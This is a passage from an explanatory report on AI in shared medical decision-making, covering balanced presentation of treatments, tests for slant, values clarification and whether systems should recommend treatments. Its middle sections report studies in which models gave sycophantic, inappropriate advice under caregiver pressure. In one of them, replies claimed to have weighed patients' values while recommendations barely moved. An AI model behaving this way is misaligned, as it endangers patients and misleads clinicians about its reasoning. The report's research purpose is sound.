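The table still covers different periods for side effects and deaths, though each row uses the same period for all three options. It also compares men by the treatment they were assigned, and 61% of those assigned to monitoring eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. In the monitoring group, 16% of the men who had one of these treatments wore pads, compared with 3% of those who had neither. That comparison isn't randomized, and a man choosing monitoring can't know whether he will later have treatment.

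Monitoring has changed too. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* warns against applying these figures directly to men whose cancer has been confirmed as low-risk with today's MRI-based methods. About a third of the men in ProtecT had intermediate- or high-risk cancer by more recent classifications. A system would need the man's risk group before telling him how closely the trial fits him. Donovan and colleagues are more reassuring about side effects, because studies of newer techniques such as robot-assisted surgery found similar patterns over shorter follow-up.

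### Testing for implicit ranking

Reading a reply carefully may not be enough to catch a slant. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors. More than half of the physicians missed at least some of the errors, and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. A slant made of true statements is probably harder to spot than an error. A more reliable check is to change one thing about the question and see whether the reply changes.

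One test of balance is to change the order in which the treatments are listed. The tester writes prompts describing many patients who express no preference, listing treatment A first in half of them and treatment B first in the rest. Readers who don't know the test's purpose then judge which treatment each reply favors. If the replies favor A 70% of the time when it is listed first and 40% of the time when it is listed second, the order has shifted the result by 30 percentage points.

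Order effect = 70 − 40 = 30 points

Lean toward A = (70 + 40)/2 − 50 = 5 points

The first figure measures how much position matters, and the second measures how much the model still favors one treatment after averaging over both orders. A tester needs both figures because a model that always favors whichever treatment comes first would score 100 and 0, while a model that always favors treatment A would score 0 and 50.

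With 100 replies in each order, the margin of error is about 13 points either way for the order effect and about 7 for the lean. The tester could be sure that order matters but not that the model leans toward A. Reducing the margin for the lean to 5 points would take about 175 replies in each order. These should come from different patient descriptions, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time adds little information when asked again about the same patient. If readers can also answer "neither", the tester should compare the share of replies favoring A with the share favoring B instead of measuring the lean from 50%.

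The tester states the same odds once as a gain and once as a loss, as Zhang and colleagues did, and counts how often the advice changes.

One way to check balance is to compare the length and detail given to each option. In the one-sided prostate answer, surgery gets 30 words and the only figure, while radiotherapy gets 9 words and monitoring gets 6. Word counts are crude, because an operation may need more explaining than a blood test. Checking which outcomes have a figure for each option is fairer and closer to the IPDAS requirement for equal detail.

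The tester also runs the same prompt several times, as Zhang and colleagues did, to see how many of the changes are random.

A reply that never mentions monitoring can pass all of these tests, because the omission is the same every time. Gheondea-Eladi's remedy is to draw the decision as a tree, with a branch for each option and its possible consequences, and mark every branch the text doesn't discuss. The same exercise revealed logically ambiguous phrasing in 6 of the 20 aids.

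Researchers have published several of these methods. The decision tree and user ratings of slant come from work on decision aids. Studies of LLMs have used the frame swap, the repeated query, and measures of how evenly a reply covers each side, such as VALUEPRISM's. The order swap applies to models what Ubel and colleagues did with readers. Splitting the result into an order effect and a lean, and counting the outcomes that have figures, are inferences from these methods. Nobody has yet shown that a system that passes such tests leads patients to better choices. The tests take few resources to rerun whenever a model changes, which fits Dullabh and colleagues' call for independent testing and regular reassessment.

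### What AI-generated decision aids leave out

The review *Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management* (Pittet, Delvallée and colleagues, 2026) applied the IPDAS criteria to chatbot-written decision aids for endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The condition affects about 10% of women of reproductive age and can cause chronic pain and infertility. No treatment works best for everyone, and women may have to weigh pain relief against fertility.

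The researchers searched for digital aids up to July 2025 and found only five expert-developed ones that they could open. On October 17, 2025, they gave five chatbots the same one-line request to generate a patient decision aid for people with endometriosis. They used the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude (Sonnet 4.5), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and asked no follow-up questions. The table shows how many aids of each kind met each of the selected criteria.

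| Criterion | Expert aids (of 5) | AI aids (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives good and bad features of the options | 5 | 4 |
| Gives them in equal detail | 3 | 4 |
| States how uncertain the outcomes are | 3 | 0 |
| Describes what living with the consequences is like | 2 | 0 |
| Cites evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Gives its date | 5 | 0 |
| Explains how its developers update it | 2 | 0 |
| Discloses funding | 2 | 0 |

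Of the five AI aids, only Perplexity's did not describe the options in equal detail, and only Perplexity's cited evidence. According to the review's text, all five gave pros and cons, but the review is inconsistent about whether Perplexity's did.

The chatbots did about as well as the experts at giving both sides similar space, which is the most visible part of balance. All five chatbot aids covered drugs and surgery, and four included complementary therapies, which only one expert aid covered. Only Gemini's aid explicitly covered fertility preservation and assisted reproduction. The others mentioned that treatment can affect fertility but did not explicitly cover these options, which is a serious gap for a woman who wants children.

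The chatbots did much worse at providing what readers need to judge the information. The missing dates matter because evidence changes. One expert developer told Pittet and colleagues that it had withdrawn its aid after a guideline update in 2024, and a woman reading an undated AI aid can't tell whether it reflects such a change. The lack of any statement about uncertainty is worse, because the aid then sounds confident, and Dullabh and colleagues cite evidence that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

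Only two of the ten aids would count as decision aids on a strict reading of the six qualifying criteria, because the other eight don't describe what the consequences are like. Lewis and colleagues use a more lenient version that also accepts an aid if it asks patients which features matter most to them, as four of the AI aids did.

The review is a limited test of what AI can do. It used one short prompt, newer models have since surpassed the free ones it tested, and the reviewers had no formal training in applying IPDAS. Two of them had helped develop a commercial line of option grids and receive consulting income from its publisher, although their review also criticizes expert aids. A developer could use ordinary software to add a date and a source list to every reply, and could instruct the model to state uncertainty. The results show what a patient was likely to get from a simple request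 in late 2025.

### The objection that nothing is neutral

The choice of outcomes in a grid, their order and the names used can each make one option look better. The prostate table starts with deaths, which are nearly equal across the options, and this favors monitoring. Starting with cancer spread would have favored surgery and radiotherapy. The row on getting up at night favors surgery, and a developer could leave it out without writing anything false. "Active monitoring" also sounds better than "no treatment for now". No grid can be perfectly neutral, and a developer who claims to have made one has probably overlooked something.

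Deciding which differences are large enough to mention also affects the ranking. Researchers often set a threshold below which a difference in a questionnaire score doesn't count. When Donovan and colleagues applied one common set of thresholds to the ProtecT results at year 7, only the difference in urinary leakage between surgery and radiotherapy was large enough to count. A table limited to such differences would have left out erections, which 30% of the monitoring group and 18% of the surgery group still had that year. Donovan and colleagues set no threshold so that patients could judge for themselves, but this makes the table longer and harder to read.

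Despite this objection, some presentations are better than others. An answer that calls lasting incontinence temporary is worse than one that gives the figure, regardless of how the rows should be ordered. Developers can also measure and reduce a tilt, and a 5-point tilt does less damage than a 50-point one.

Putting the options in random order is a popular but partial fix. In the earlier arithmetic, it would stop the order effect from favoring one treatment across the whole population, but the 5-point lean would remain, and the treatment the reply favored would still depend on chance for at least 30 of every 100 patients. It is better to first reduce the order effect by showing all the options together, then randomize any order that remains.

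If one treatment does better on nearly every outcome, a balanced grid will show that rather than make every option look equally attractive. Giving options equal space can also mislead patients when some have weaker evidence than others. Pittet and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 70% of people with endometriosis used self-management techniques such as heat, diet or breathing exercises, so an aid that leaves these out ignores what many patients already do. But the evidence for many of these approaches is thin, and the four AI aids that included complementary therapies did not indicate how uncertain the outcomes were, so a patient could think that acupuncture is as well studied as surgery.

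## How can a system learn what a patient values, and does it use it?

Even with a fair table of outcomes, a patient has to work out for herself how much each outcome matters. A system can fit its advice to her only if it learns this too. Values clarification is any method that helps patients work out and state which outcomes matter most to them. Some decision aids describe the options and encourage patients to reflect. Others give patients a task, such as scoring outcomes or choosing between imaginary treatments. One AI-based aid for knee surgery combines such questions with predictions.

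### How the main methods work

The simplest method is to have the patient rate each outcome, perhaps from 0 to 100. In a common variant, she divides 100 points among the outcomes. Both methods are quick, but the answers can be ambiguous. In the earlier worked example, surgery relieves 90 of 100 patients and leaves 10 with lasting harm, while conservative care relieves 60 and harms 1. Suppose a patient gives 50 points to relief and 50 to avoiding harm. If she means that one case of harm is as bad as one case of relief is good, then c (the weight of harm relative to relief) is 1, and surgery scores 0.21 higher. If she means that the 30 extra cases of relief matter as much as the 9 extra cases of harm, c is 3.3 and the treatments score equally. Swing weighting removes the ambiguity by asking her to score the change in each outcome from its worst level to its best.

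In a time trade-off, the patient chooses between ten years with a health problem and a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the healthy life until the two options seem equally good to her. If eight healthy years seem as good as ten years with the problem, the problem's value is 8/10, or 0.8. The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The patient imagines a treatment that brings full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The value is the p at which taking the treatment and living with the problem seem equally good to her.

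In conjoint analysis, a patient ranks, rates or chooses among imaginary treatments that combine several features, such as effectiveness, side effects and how she takes the drug. A statistical model then finds the feature weights that best reproduce her answers, much as VALUEPRISM inferred models' priorities from their choices. Adaptive versions use her early answers to pick the later questions.

In pairwise methods, the patient compares two things at a time. With the analytic hierarchy process, she judges how many times as important one outcome is as another. With PAPRIKA, a newer method, she says which of two imaginary treatments she prefers when they differ on only two features.

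### From choices to weights

Three pairwise choices are enough to estimate c for an imagined patient. Each figure is out of 100 patients.

| Treatment A | Treatment B | She picks | What her choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves 80, harms 10 | Relieves 60, harms 5 | A | 20 > 5c, so c is below 4 |
| Relieves 80, harms 15 | Relieves 60, harms 5 | B | 20 < 10c, so c is above 2 |
| Relieves 75, harms 10 | Relieves 60, harms 5 | A | 15 > 5c, so c is below 3 |

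Her answers put c, the weight she gives harm relative to relief, between 2 and 3. If the two weights must add up to 100%, harm gets c/(1 + c), which is 67% to 75%, and relief gets the rest. Surgery's lead in the real choice is 0.30 − 0.09c, which falls from 0.12 to 0.03 as c rises from 2 to 3, so surgery fits her answers. A careful system would add that this result depends on the best estimate of relief. If surgery relieves only 15 more patients per 100, the low end of the earlier range, conservative care fits her better.

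Suppose that, in a fourth question, she turns down a treatment that relieves 85 and harms 10 for one that relieves 60 and harms 5. That implies a c above 5, which contradicts her earlier answers. She may have misread a question or not yet made up her mind. Ozdemir, Veldwijk and colleagues, in *Unlocking Patient Preferences*, suggest that inconsistent answers can show that a patient needs more information, guidance or time. Software that reports only the best-fitting weight would hide the contradiction.

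### No method has proved best

Researchers in Munich compared five methods in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (2025). They asked people to imagine a severe, progressive disease with three possible treatments, then try each method and rate it on a five-point scale. Of the 258 people who started the online questionnaire, 123 finished.

Participants liked PAPRIKA best. It scored 4.0 on whether they could express which treatment they preferred, compared with 3.6 for the standard gamble, 3.5 for the time trade-off, 3.3 for dividing points and 3.1 for best-worst scaling, in which people pick the most and least important items from small sets. Dividing points and best-worst scaling scored best on complexity but worst on satisfaction. Three participants commented that the standard gamble and time trade-off were too theoretical or distressing. Although 82% could imagine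 using at least one of the methods for a real decision, several wanted a doctor involved.

These ratings probably show the methods at their best, because nearly all the participants were well educated and comfortable with computers, and the disease was imaginary. The researchers also did not test whether the five methods would give the same person the same answer, or which measured preferences most accurately, so a method that felt expressive could still produce the wrong weights.

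In *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, Van Til, Peay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies published up to April 2023 and concluded that no method has proved best. The most common methods were adaptive conjoint analysis, ratings and the analytic hierarchy process. Seven controlled studies measured decisional conflict, and only two or three (the review's text is inconsistent about one) found that it fell more with these methods than with ordinary information or quiet reflection. Only ten of the 50 studies limited recruitment to patients who were facing the decision at the time.

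Some of these exercises took three minutes and others half an hour. An LLM could make them less tiring by asking the questions in ordinary conversation and explaining whatever the patient doesn't follow. But the wording would then vary from patient to patient, and wording can change the answers.

### When the questions shape the answer

All these methods work best if the patient already has a preference to measure, but many patients don't. A man who has just learned that he has prostate cancer may never have considered how leaking urine compares with a small difference in his chance of dying. He may form a view only as he answers the questions, so the questions can influence that view.

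A system can steer patients through its list of outcomes. An outcome that isn't on the list gets no weight, and van Til and colleagues found only three studies in which users could add their own. Overlapping outcomes can get too much weight. Suppose an exercise about surgery lists less pain, better sleep and easier walking as separate benefits, but has only one entry for lasting harm. A patient who spreads 100 points evenly gives 75 to the benefits. If they were combined into one entry, she would give them 50.

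Feedback can also steer users. In 18 of the 50 studies, the tool showed users which real treatment suited them, in phrases such as "your best match is". This is a recommendation based on a few minutes of answers to questions that someone else chose.

A conversational system can also supply the patient's reasons. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI agent that people train to speak for them in advance care planning, which means deciding what care they would want if they could no longer choose. The agent and the participants agreed 86.7% of the time. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant was persuaded by its reasoning. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Choo, one of the researchers, says that a system that supplies the words also shapes them, and warns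 against treating the 86.7% as a measure of success because it could partly reflect people going along with the agent.

Influence isn't always a problem, since people also work out what they want by talking to friends and doctors. But a patient should be able to notice and undo it. A system can help by asking an open question before showing a list, so that her own concerns come first. It can also ask about an important trade-off again later in different words, and follow up if her answer changes.

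### Basu's experiment

Knowing a patient's values helps only if the system uses them. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026), a physician, tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 use them. Basu took two short cases from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

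Each case had 13 versions. One stated no patient preference, and the other twelve were pairs of opposing statements on six topics: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional treatment. For example, one patient said that quality of life mattered more than length of life, and another wanted to live as long as possible despite side effects. Four models responded to every version of both cases, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

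Basu defined four measures:

- The default value orientation is the model's average score, for aggressiveness and for risk, when it has no information about the patient's preferences.
- The value sensitivity index is the size of the change in aggressiveness after a patient's statement, divided by 4, the largest possible change. A move from 4 to 3 scores 0.25.
- The directional concordance rate is the share of statements that moved the score in the expected direction. It uses only the eight statements that Basu expected to make treatment more or less aggressive.
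- The value acknowledgment rate is the share of replies in which the model reports that it considered the patient's values.

| Model | Default aggressiveness (1–5) | Sensitivity index | Directional concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.625 |

Every usable reply to a patient's statement indicated that the model had considered her values, but the recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on the five-point scale. A doctor who reads that a model has considered the patient's wishes therefore learns little about whether they changed the recommendation. This result was also nearly guaranteed, because the instructions told the models to incorporate stated preferences and the reply form had a true-or-false field for whether they had.

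The small shifts are harder to interpret. Claude and Gemini started at 2.0, so no statement could lower their average by more than one point, which caps the index at 0.25 for the four statements that call for gentler treatment. A person with chest discomfort may also need much the same tests whatever her attitude to risk. No clinician judged how much each recommendation should have changed, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that ignores the patient's values from one that correctly keeps its recommendation.

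The study is also very small, with two cases and one run of each combination, and it relied on the models' own aggressiveness scores. GPT-5.2 and Gemini differed in concordance by one statement out of eight. Basu presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger version with 20 to 30 cases and a panel of clinicians. Still, the result is consistent with VALUEPRISM, where reversing the value-laden sentences left most answers unchanged.

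### Six attempted fixes

Basu then tested six changes to the prompts in another 78 trials, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Without any change, the sensitivity index for this case was 0.167 and the concordance rate was 0.5.

Requiring the model to score every option against several criteria raised concordance to 0.625 and the index to 0.229, as did requiring it to report its own default leanings first. The gain in concordance is again one more statement out of eight. Giving the model worked examples, or asking what it would recommend to a patient with opposite values, raised the index by the same amount without improving concordance. Telling the model to list the patient's values before answering slightly lowered the index, to 0.146.

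The last change added a second prompt to audit the recommendation for ethical problems. This could not have had an effect, because Basu recorded the auditor's comments but did not use them to revise the recommendation. None of the six changes made a statistically significant difference, but with 13 trials for each, only a very large effect would have been significant.

Worked examples also barely helped in a larger test. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) showed LLMs samples of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney, then asked the models to predict that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 samples predicted 82% of decisions when people had to choose and 76% when they could remain undecided, so the samples contained information that the LLMs made little use of. This suggests using an LLM to talk with the patient and explain the questions, and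 a simple statistical model to work out her weights, as in the three-question example.

### Agreeing with whatever the user wants

A model can also agree with users or try to please them at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A system built to follow patients' preferences could become sycophantic.

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and reference works, divided equally among older adults, children and animals. A simulated caregiver asked the model for advice and then continued the conversation for up to five turns. In one version the caregiver stated no preference, and in another the caregiver kept asking for an option that the guidelines showed to be worse for the patient. Among cases in which a model's advice was appropriate when the caregiver first asked neutrally, the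 table gives the percentage in which it had become inappropriate by the fifth turn.

| Model | Caregiver has no preference | Caregiver prefers the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9 | 33.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8 | 74.9 |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice more often as caregivers kept asking for the worse option. It did so in 7% of cases in its first reply, 42% after one more message, and 70% by the end. In one conversation about a baby who was spitting up, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine while still raising clinical objections. Pressure may partly explain the difference from Basu's result. Basu's models replied once to a single statement of general values, while these caregivers repeatedly asked for a particular treatment.

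The figures in the table are probably too high because they rely on another LLM's ratings of the advice. In a subset that two medical trainees also reviewed, pressure increased switching by 47 percentage points based on the LLM's ratings, but by 20 and 17 points based on the trainees' ratings. Even the lower figures are large for advice that a worried parent might follow.

The models were about as sensitive to pressure from a caregiver as to pressure from the patient. In 112 cases that an older patient could plausibly have asked about, switching rose by 35 points when the patient wanted the worse option and by 33 when an adult child did. When a caregiver applied the pressure, the models asked about the patient's own wishes, or recommended checking them, in fewer than a fifth of the replies the researchers examined.

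A doctor's mistakes can also make a model less accurate. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight models the facts of 61 published medical cases, with or without a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o, a much older model, listed it 29.8 points less often.

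Some of the misleading reasoning included dangerous next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had rated potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy and preserved the benefit of good input in the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of 20 repeated runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%.

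### Telling respect from flattery

A diagnosis is right or wrong, so a researcher can see when a model has made it worse by agreeing with the user. In a preference-sensitive decision, a model may be right to change its recommendation after hearing from the patient. When a man with prostate cancer says he would accept more risk to avoid incontinence, the recommendation may move toward monitoring, but the model must not change its estimate of the chance that the cancer will spread or its account of how good the evidence is. Testers can check this by giving the model the same case with opposite preferences and comparing the figures in its replies.

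It helps to separate what patients value from what they believe and what they request. "I care most about staying active" is a value and should influence the advice. "Injections can't cause lasting harm" is a belief, which the system should correct if it is false. "I want the injections" is a request, and the system needs to find out why the patient wants them.

Suppose that in the worked example a course of injections relieves 55 of 100 patients and leaves 12 with lasting harm. Surgery and conservative care both do better on each outcome, so no value of c can justify the injections. A patient who asks for them may have a false belief, or may care about something outside the table. If he can't take time off for an operation, he has a good reason to avoid surgery, but conservative care would solve that problem too. If he still wants the injections after hearing the figures, the system can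 help him raise it with his doctor, but it shouldn't tell him that they are as good as the other options.

An adult who understands the consequences may refuse even a clearly better treatment, and accepting that refusal isn't flattery. Mishra and colleagues' measure of agreement with the worse option counts replies that permit it together with replies that recommend it, so it can't fully separate accepting a refusal from flattery. Parents have less authority to refuse treatment for a child, so giving way to them is more clearly a failure.

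Another useful sign is how a system responds to persistence. It has reason to reconsider when a patient explains a new constraint, but not when the patient repeats the same request for the fifth time. In the caregiver study, the clinical facts stayed the same throughout, yet caregivers who stressed practical difficulties got more inappropriate advice. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of inappropriate advice rose from 34% to 65%. Such difficulties can be real, and a good adviser would look for a safe plan that the family can manage.

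Instructions help somewhat. In the children's cases, Mishra and colleagues told the models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences. This reduced how often the models switched when caregivers pressed for the worse option, from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Patients who cannot speak

Some patients can't say what they want because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia, and most people leave no written instructions. A surrogate, usually a relative, then tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgment. Surrogates get this wrong about a third of the time, according to a systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. Their own values may be part of the reason. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining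 Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences. A model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics object that this treats the patient as an average member of a group, when the decision should reflect the patient's own values.

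*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds to this objection by proposing to fine-tune an LLM on material from the individual patient, such as social media posts, so that its predictions reflect that person. The surrogate would have evidence to consult and might feel less alone with the decision.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma for this idea. If the patient's records contain relevant evidence about her wishes, the surrogate can use it directly and doesn't need a prediction. If they don't, the model has nothing about her to learn from. But useful evidence may be scattered across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. The dilemma still suggests a more modest tool, which would find the relevant passages and show them to the surrogate, with dates, instead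 of predicting what the patient would choose.

Another objection is that even an accurate prediction isn't enough, because respecting a person means understanding the reasons for her choice, and a prediction can be right by luck. Surrogates can also be right by luck, and they often have no better evidence. The objection is much stronger against using the prediction to make the decision than against giving it to a relative who knew the patient.

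*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng) found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of people's choices between imaginary treatments, roughly as well as surrogates do. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then leveled off. A later poster by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, notes that the earlier work used people with similar preferences, so it remains unclear whether LLMs can predict the choices of individuals who differ from the average. A program that always predicted the majority's choice could be right just as often without using any information about the individual.

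The 86.7% agreement in the care planning study has a related weakness. Participants could speak for themselves, correct the agent, and change their minds, and some did. An unconscious patient can do none of these, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate the agent would be when it is needed.

Earp and colleagues continue to defend the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a version that a person would use while she can still decide. It would learn how her priorities change from one situation to another, show which values drive each suggestion, and point out inconsistencies. This avoids the hardest problem, because she can reject a wrong prediction while there is still time. Her relatives would also have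 a record of what she said and why, which they could weigh against what they know of her.

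## Should the system recommend a treatment at all?

Once a system has some idea of what a patient values, it can name the treatment that seems to fit, rank all the treatments, or show only their outcomes. Ethicists disagree about which of these respects the patient. A central example in their debate is a system that ranked treatments without asking what patients valued.

### McDougall's argument against fixed rankings

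That system was Watson for Oncology, which IBM marketed to cancer doctors. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) describes how it worked. Watson took a patient's details from the medical record, searched hundreds of journals and textbooks, and drew on training by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. It then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer coming back. Doctors could also look up side effects.

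McDougall objects that this order applies one value to everybody. One person with terminal cancer may want palliative care, while another with the same cancer may want more chemotherapy. Nothing in the list shows that it rests on a value, so doctor and patient may think the computer has worked out the right answer. McDougall describes Watson's value as maximizing lifespan, but disease-free survival isn't quite the same, because a treatment can delay a cancer's return without lengthening life. A doctor would have to look closely at the statistics to find out which value determined the order.

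A defender of Watson could reply that the patient's values come in when she and her doctor discuss the list. McDougall thinks this is too late, because the patient is then reacting to an order that someone else has set. In the earlier example, a system that ranked by relief alone would put surgery first for everyone. A patient who thinks lasting harm is four times as bad as relief is good does better with conservative care, but she would have to argue against the top-ranked treatment to get it. McDougall is even more worried about a system that gives a single recommendation.

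The proposed remedy is value-flexible design, in which the ranking changes with the individual patient's values. McDougall points to a precedent in urban planning, where the designers of a simulation chose not to favor any group's values in advance and let each group judge the alternatives by its own. A medical system built this way might improve on ordinary practice, because few doctors consistently involve patients in decisions, and a system that requires the patient's goals as input would prompt doctors and patients to discuss them.

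### Is ranking only advice?

Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, finds three problems with this argument. One is that Watson used machine learning and should not have been called AI, which is a more alarming name. This matters little here, since a list of treatments ordered by survival affects a patient the same way whatever the software is called.

Another objection is that McDougall judges a whole technology by one version of one product. Di Nucci thinks machine learning is well suited to tailoring advice to individuals, and better placed to do it than overworked oncologists. Di Nucci comes close to agreeing with McDougall, though, by accepting that Watson must take patients' values into account. Their remaining disagreement is about how well systems will do so, and the evidence since then is mixed. A patient's priorities can be estimated from a few well-chosen questions,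 but the recommendations in Basu's pilot barely changed when patients stated their priorities.

Di Nucci's most important objection is that Watson only advises, while the doctor and patient decide. On this view, respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision, but not in producing the advice. Doctors have always put pressure on patients through the way they give advice, and Di Nucci hopes that the supposed neutrality of algorithms might reduce it, while conceding in a footnote that programmers can build their own biases into software. Di Nucci also has the opposite worry to McDougall's, that adding the patient's values to the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical, so that nobody could responsibly base a shared decision on it.

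Opacity is a good objection to a system that outputs only "surgery: 0.70", because nobody can tell how much of the score comes from trials and how much from the patient's answers. A system can avoid this problem by showing the outcomes first and then applying the patient's values in a separate, visible step. Leaving those values out wouldn't make the ranking purely medical, since Watson's ranking already depended on a value judgment.

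The line between advice and decision protects patients more when people depart freely from advice. *Ethics of medical AI*, a later chapter by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), describes a continuum of uses, from giving Watson very little influence to giving it full control over what the doctor recommends. It also examines the main evidence for Watson's quality, its agreement with doctors. In an Indian study, Watson's recommendations matched oncologists' choices in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases. A study in Thailand found 83% agreement overall. Both studies counted a case as agreement if the doctors' choice was among the green or amber treatments, even if Watson recommended another treatment more strongly. IBM funded the Indian study and employed some of the Thai study's co-authors. Even perfect agreement would show little about patients' values, since a system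 that always recommended mastectomy would have matched the choices of Rapid City's surgeon nearly every time.

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) look for a way to test the claims in this dispute. They borrow the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which is how well a person can reason her way to a choice, and practical autonomy, which is whether she can act on it. How Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, for instance if the green label leads a patient to believe the other treatments are mistakes. How it produces those results might affect practical autonomy, because the treatment that suits her may not appear on the list if the underlying studies never measured the outcome she cares about.

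They propose to estimate the effect by measuring what they call value-congruence. This is essentially values-choice concordance, a measure from research on decision aids of how well the treatment chosen matches what the informed patient says matters. If patients whose doctors use a ranking system get matching treatments less often than other patients, McDougall is right to worry. Researchers would have to ask patients about their values before showing them the ranking. Otherwise, a woman might say relief matters most to her because the ranking showed surgery in green, and her choice of surgery would still count as a match.

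### Cut-offs contain values too

A system can apply values other than the patient's without ranking any treatments. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and three colleagues made this point in 2022 about software that reads scans, and Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes their argument. This software usually calculates a probability, such as the chance that a mammogram shows cancer. The developer can hide the probability and set a cut-off above which the screen shows only a recommendation to call the woman back for more tests, typically a biopsy.

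A little arithmetic shows what a cut-off contains. Suppose a missed cancer is k times as bad as an unnecessary recall. For a woman whose chance of cancer is p, recall is the better choice when

pk > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k)

If a woman thinks a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, her cut-off for acting on a scan should be a 1/21 chance of cancer, or about 5%. If she thinks it is 5 times as bad, the cut-off should be about 17%. Two women who differ in this way should therefore get different advice, even if they have the same scan and the same 10% chance of cancer.

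The same formula can be used to work out how a given cut-off weighs the two errors. Stanford HAI describes the usual practice with an illustrative cut-off of 80%, which makes sense only for someone who thinks an unnecessary recall is four times as bad as a missed cancer. Few women would agree, so a cut-off that sounds careful can imply an extreme view of the risks.

Birch and colleagues suggest giving patients a short questionnaire about risk, like those that financial advisers use. They support two designs. In one, the software gives the clinician only the probability, to combine with the patient's answers. In the other, it adds a recommendation tailored to those answers, which the clinician can overrule. They keep a clinician involved in both designs, partly because the patient groups they surveyed resisted leaving the decision to AI. They concede that some patients have no preference or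 would rather not state one, and that the software needs a sensible default for them. This limits McDougall's remedy, because even a value-flexible system needs a default for a patient who gives it no values. The system should at least tell her that it is using one.

### The case for giving advice

Quill and Brody (1996), in *Physician recommendations and patient autonomy*, argue that refusing to recommend a treatment serves patients badly, even if it looks like the safest way to respect them. They describe an "independent choice" model, in which doctors present the options and the odds but keep their own experience and recommendations to themselves. In their view, this confuses independence with autonomy, since a person can listen to advice and still choose freely. Under their alternative, "enhanced autonomy", doctor and patient exchange views openly, the doctor makes a recommendation, and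 they work through any disagreement.

A list of options without a recommendation can leave a patient alone with a hard decision. The earlier table for prostate cancer has nine rows and three treatments, so a newly diagnosed man faces 27 entries with no help in weighing them. Patients ask their doctors "What would you do?", and some repeat the question when they don't get an answer. The three-part conversation in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* lets the doctor answer with a recommendation.

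A system that withholds a recommendation can still influence the patient's choice. The order of the options, the wording and missing figures can all favor one treatment, and a patient can more easily question an explicit recommendation than a slant she hasn't noticed.

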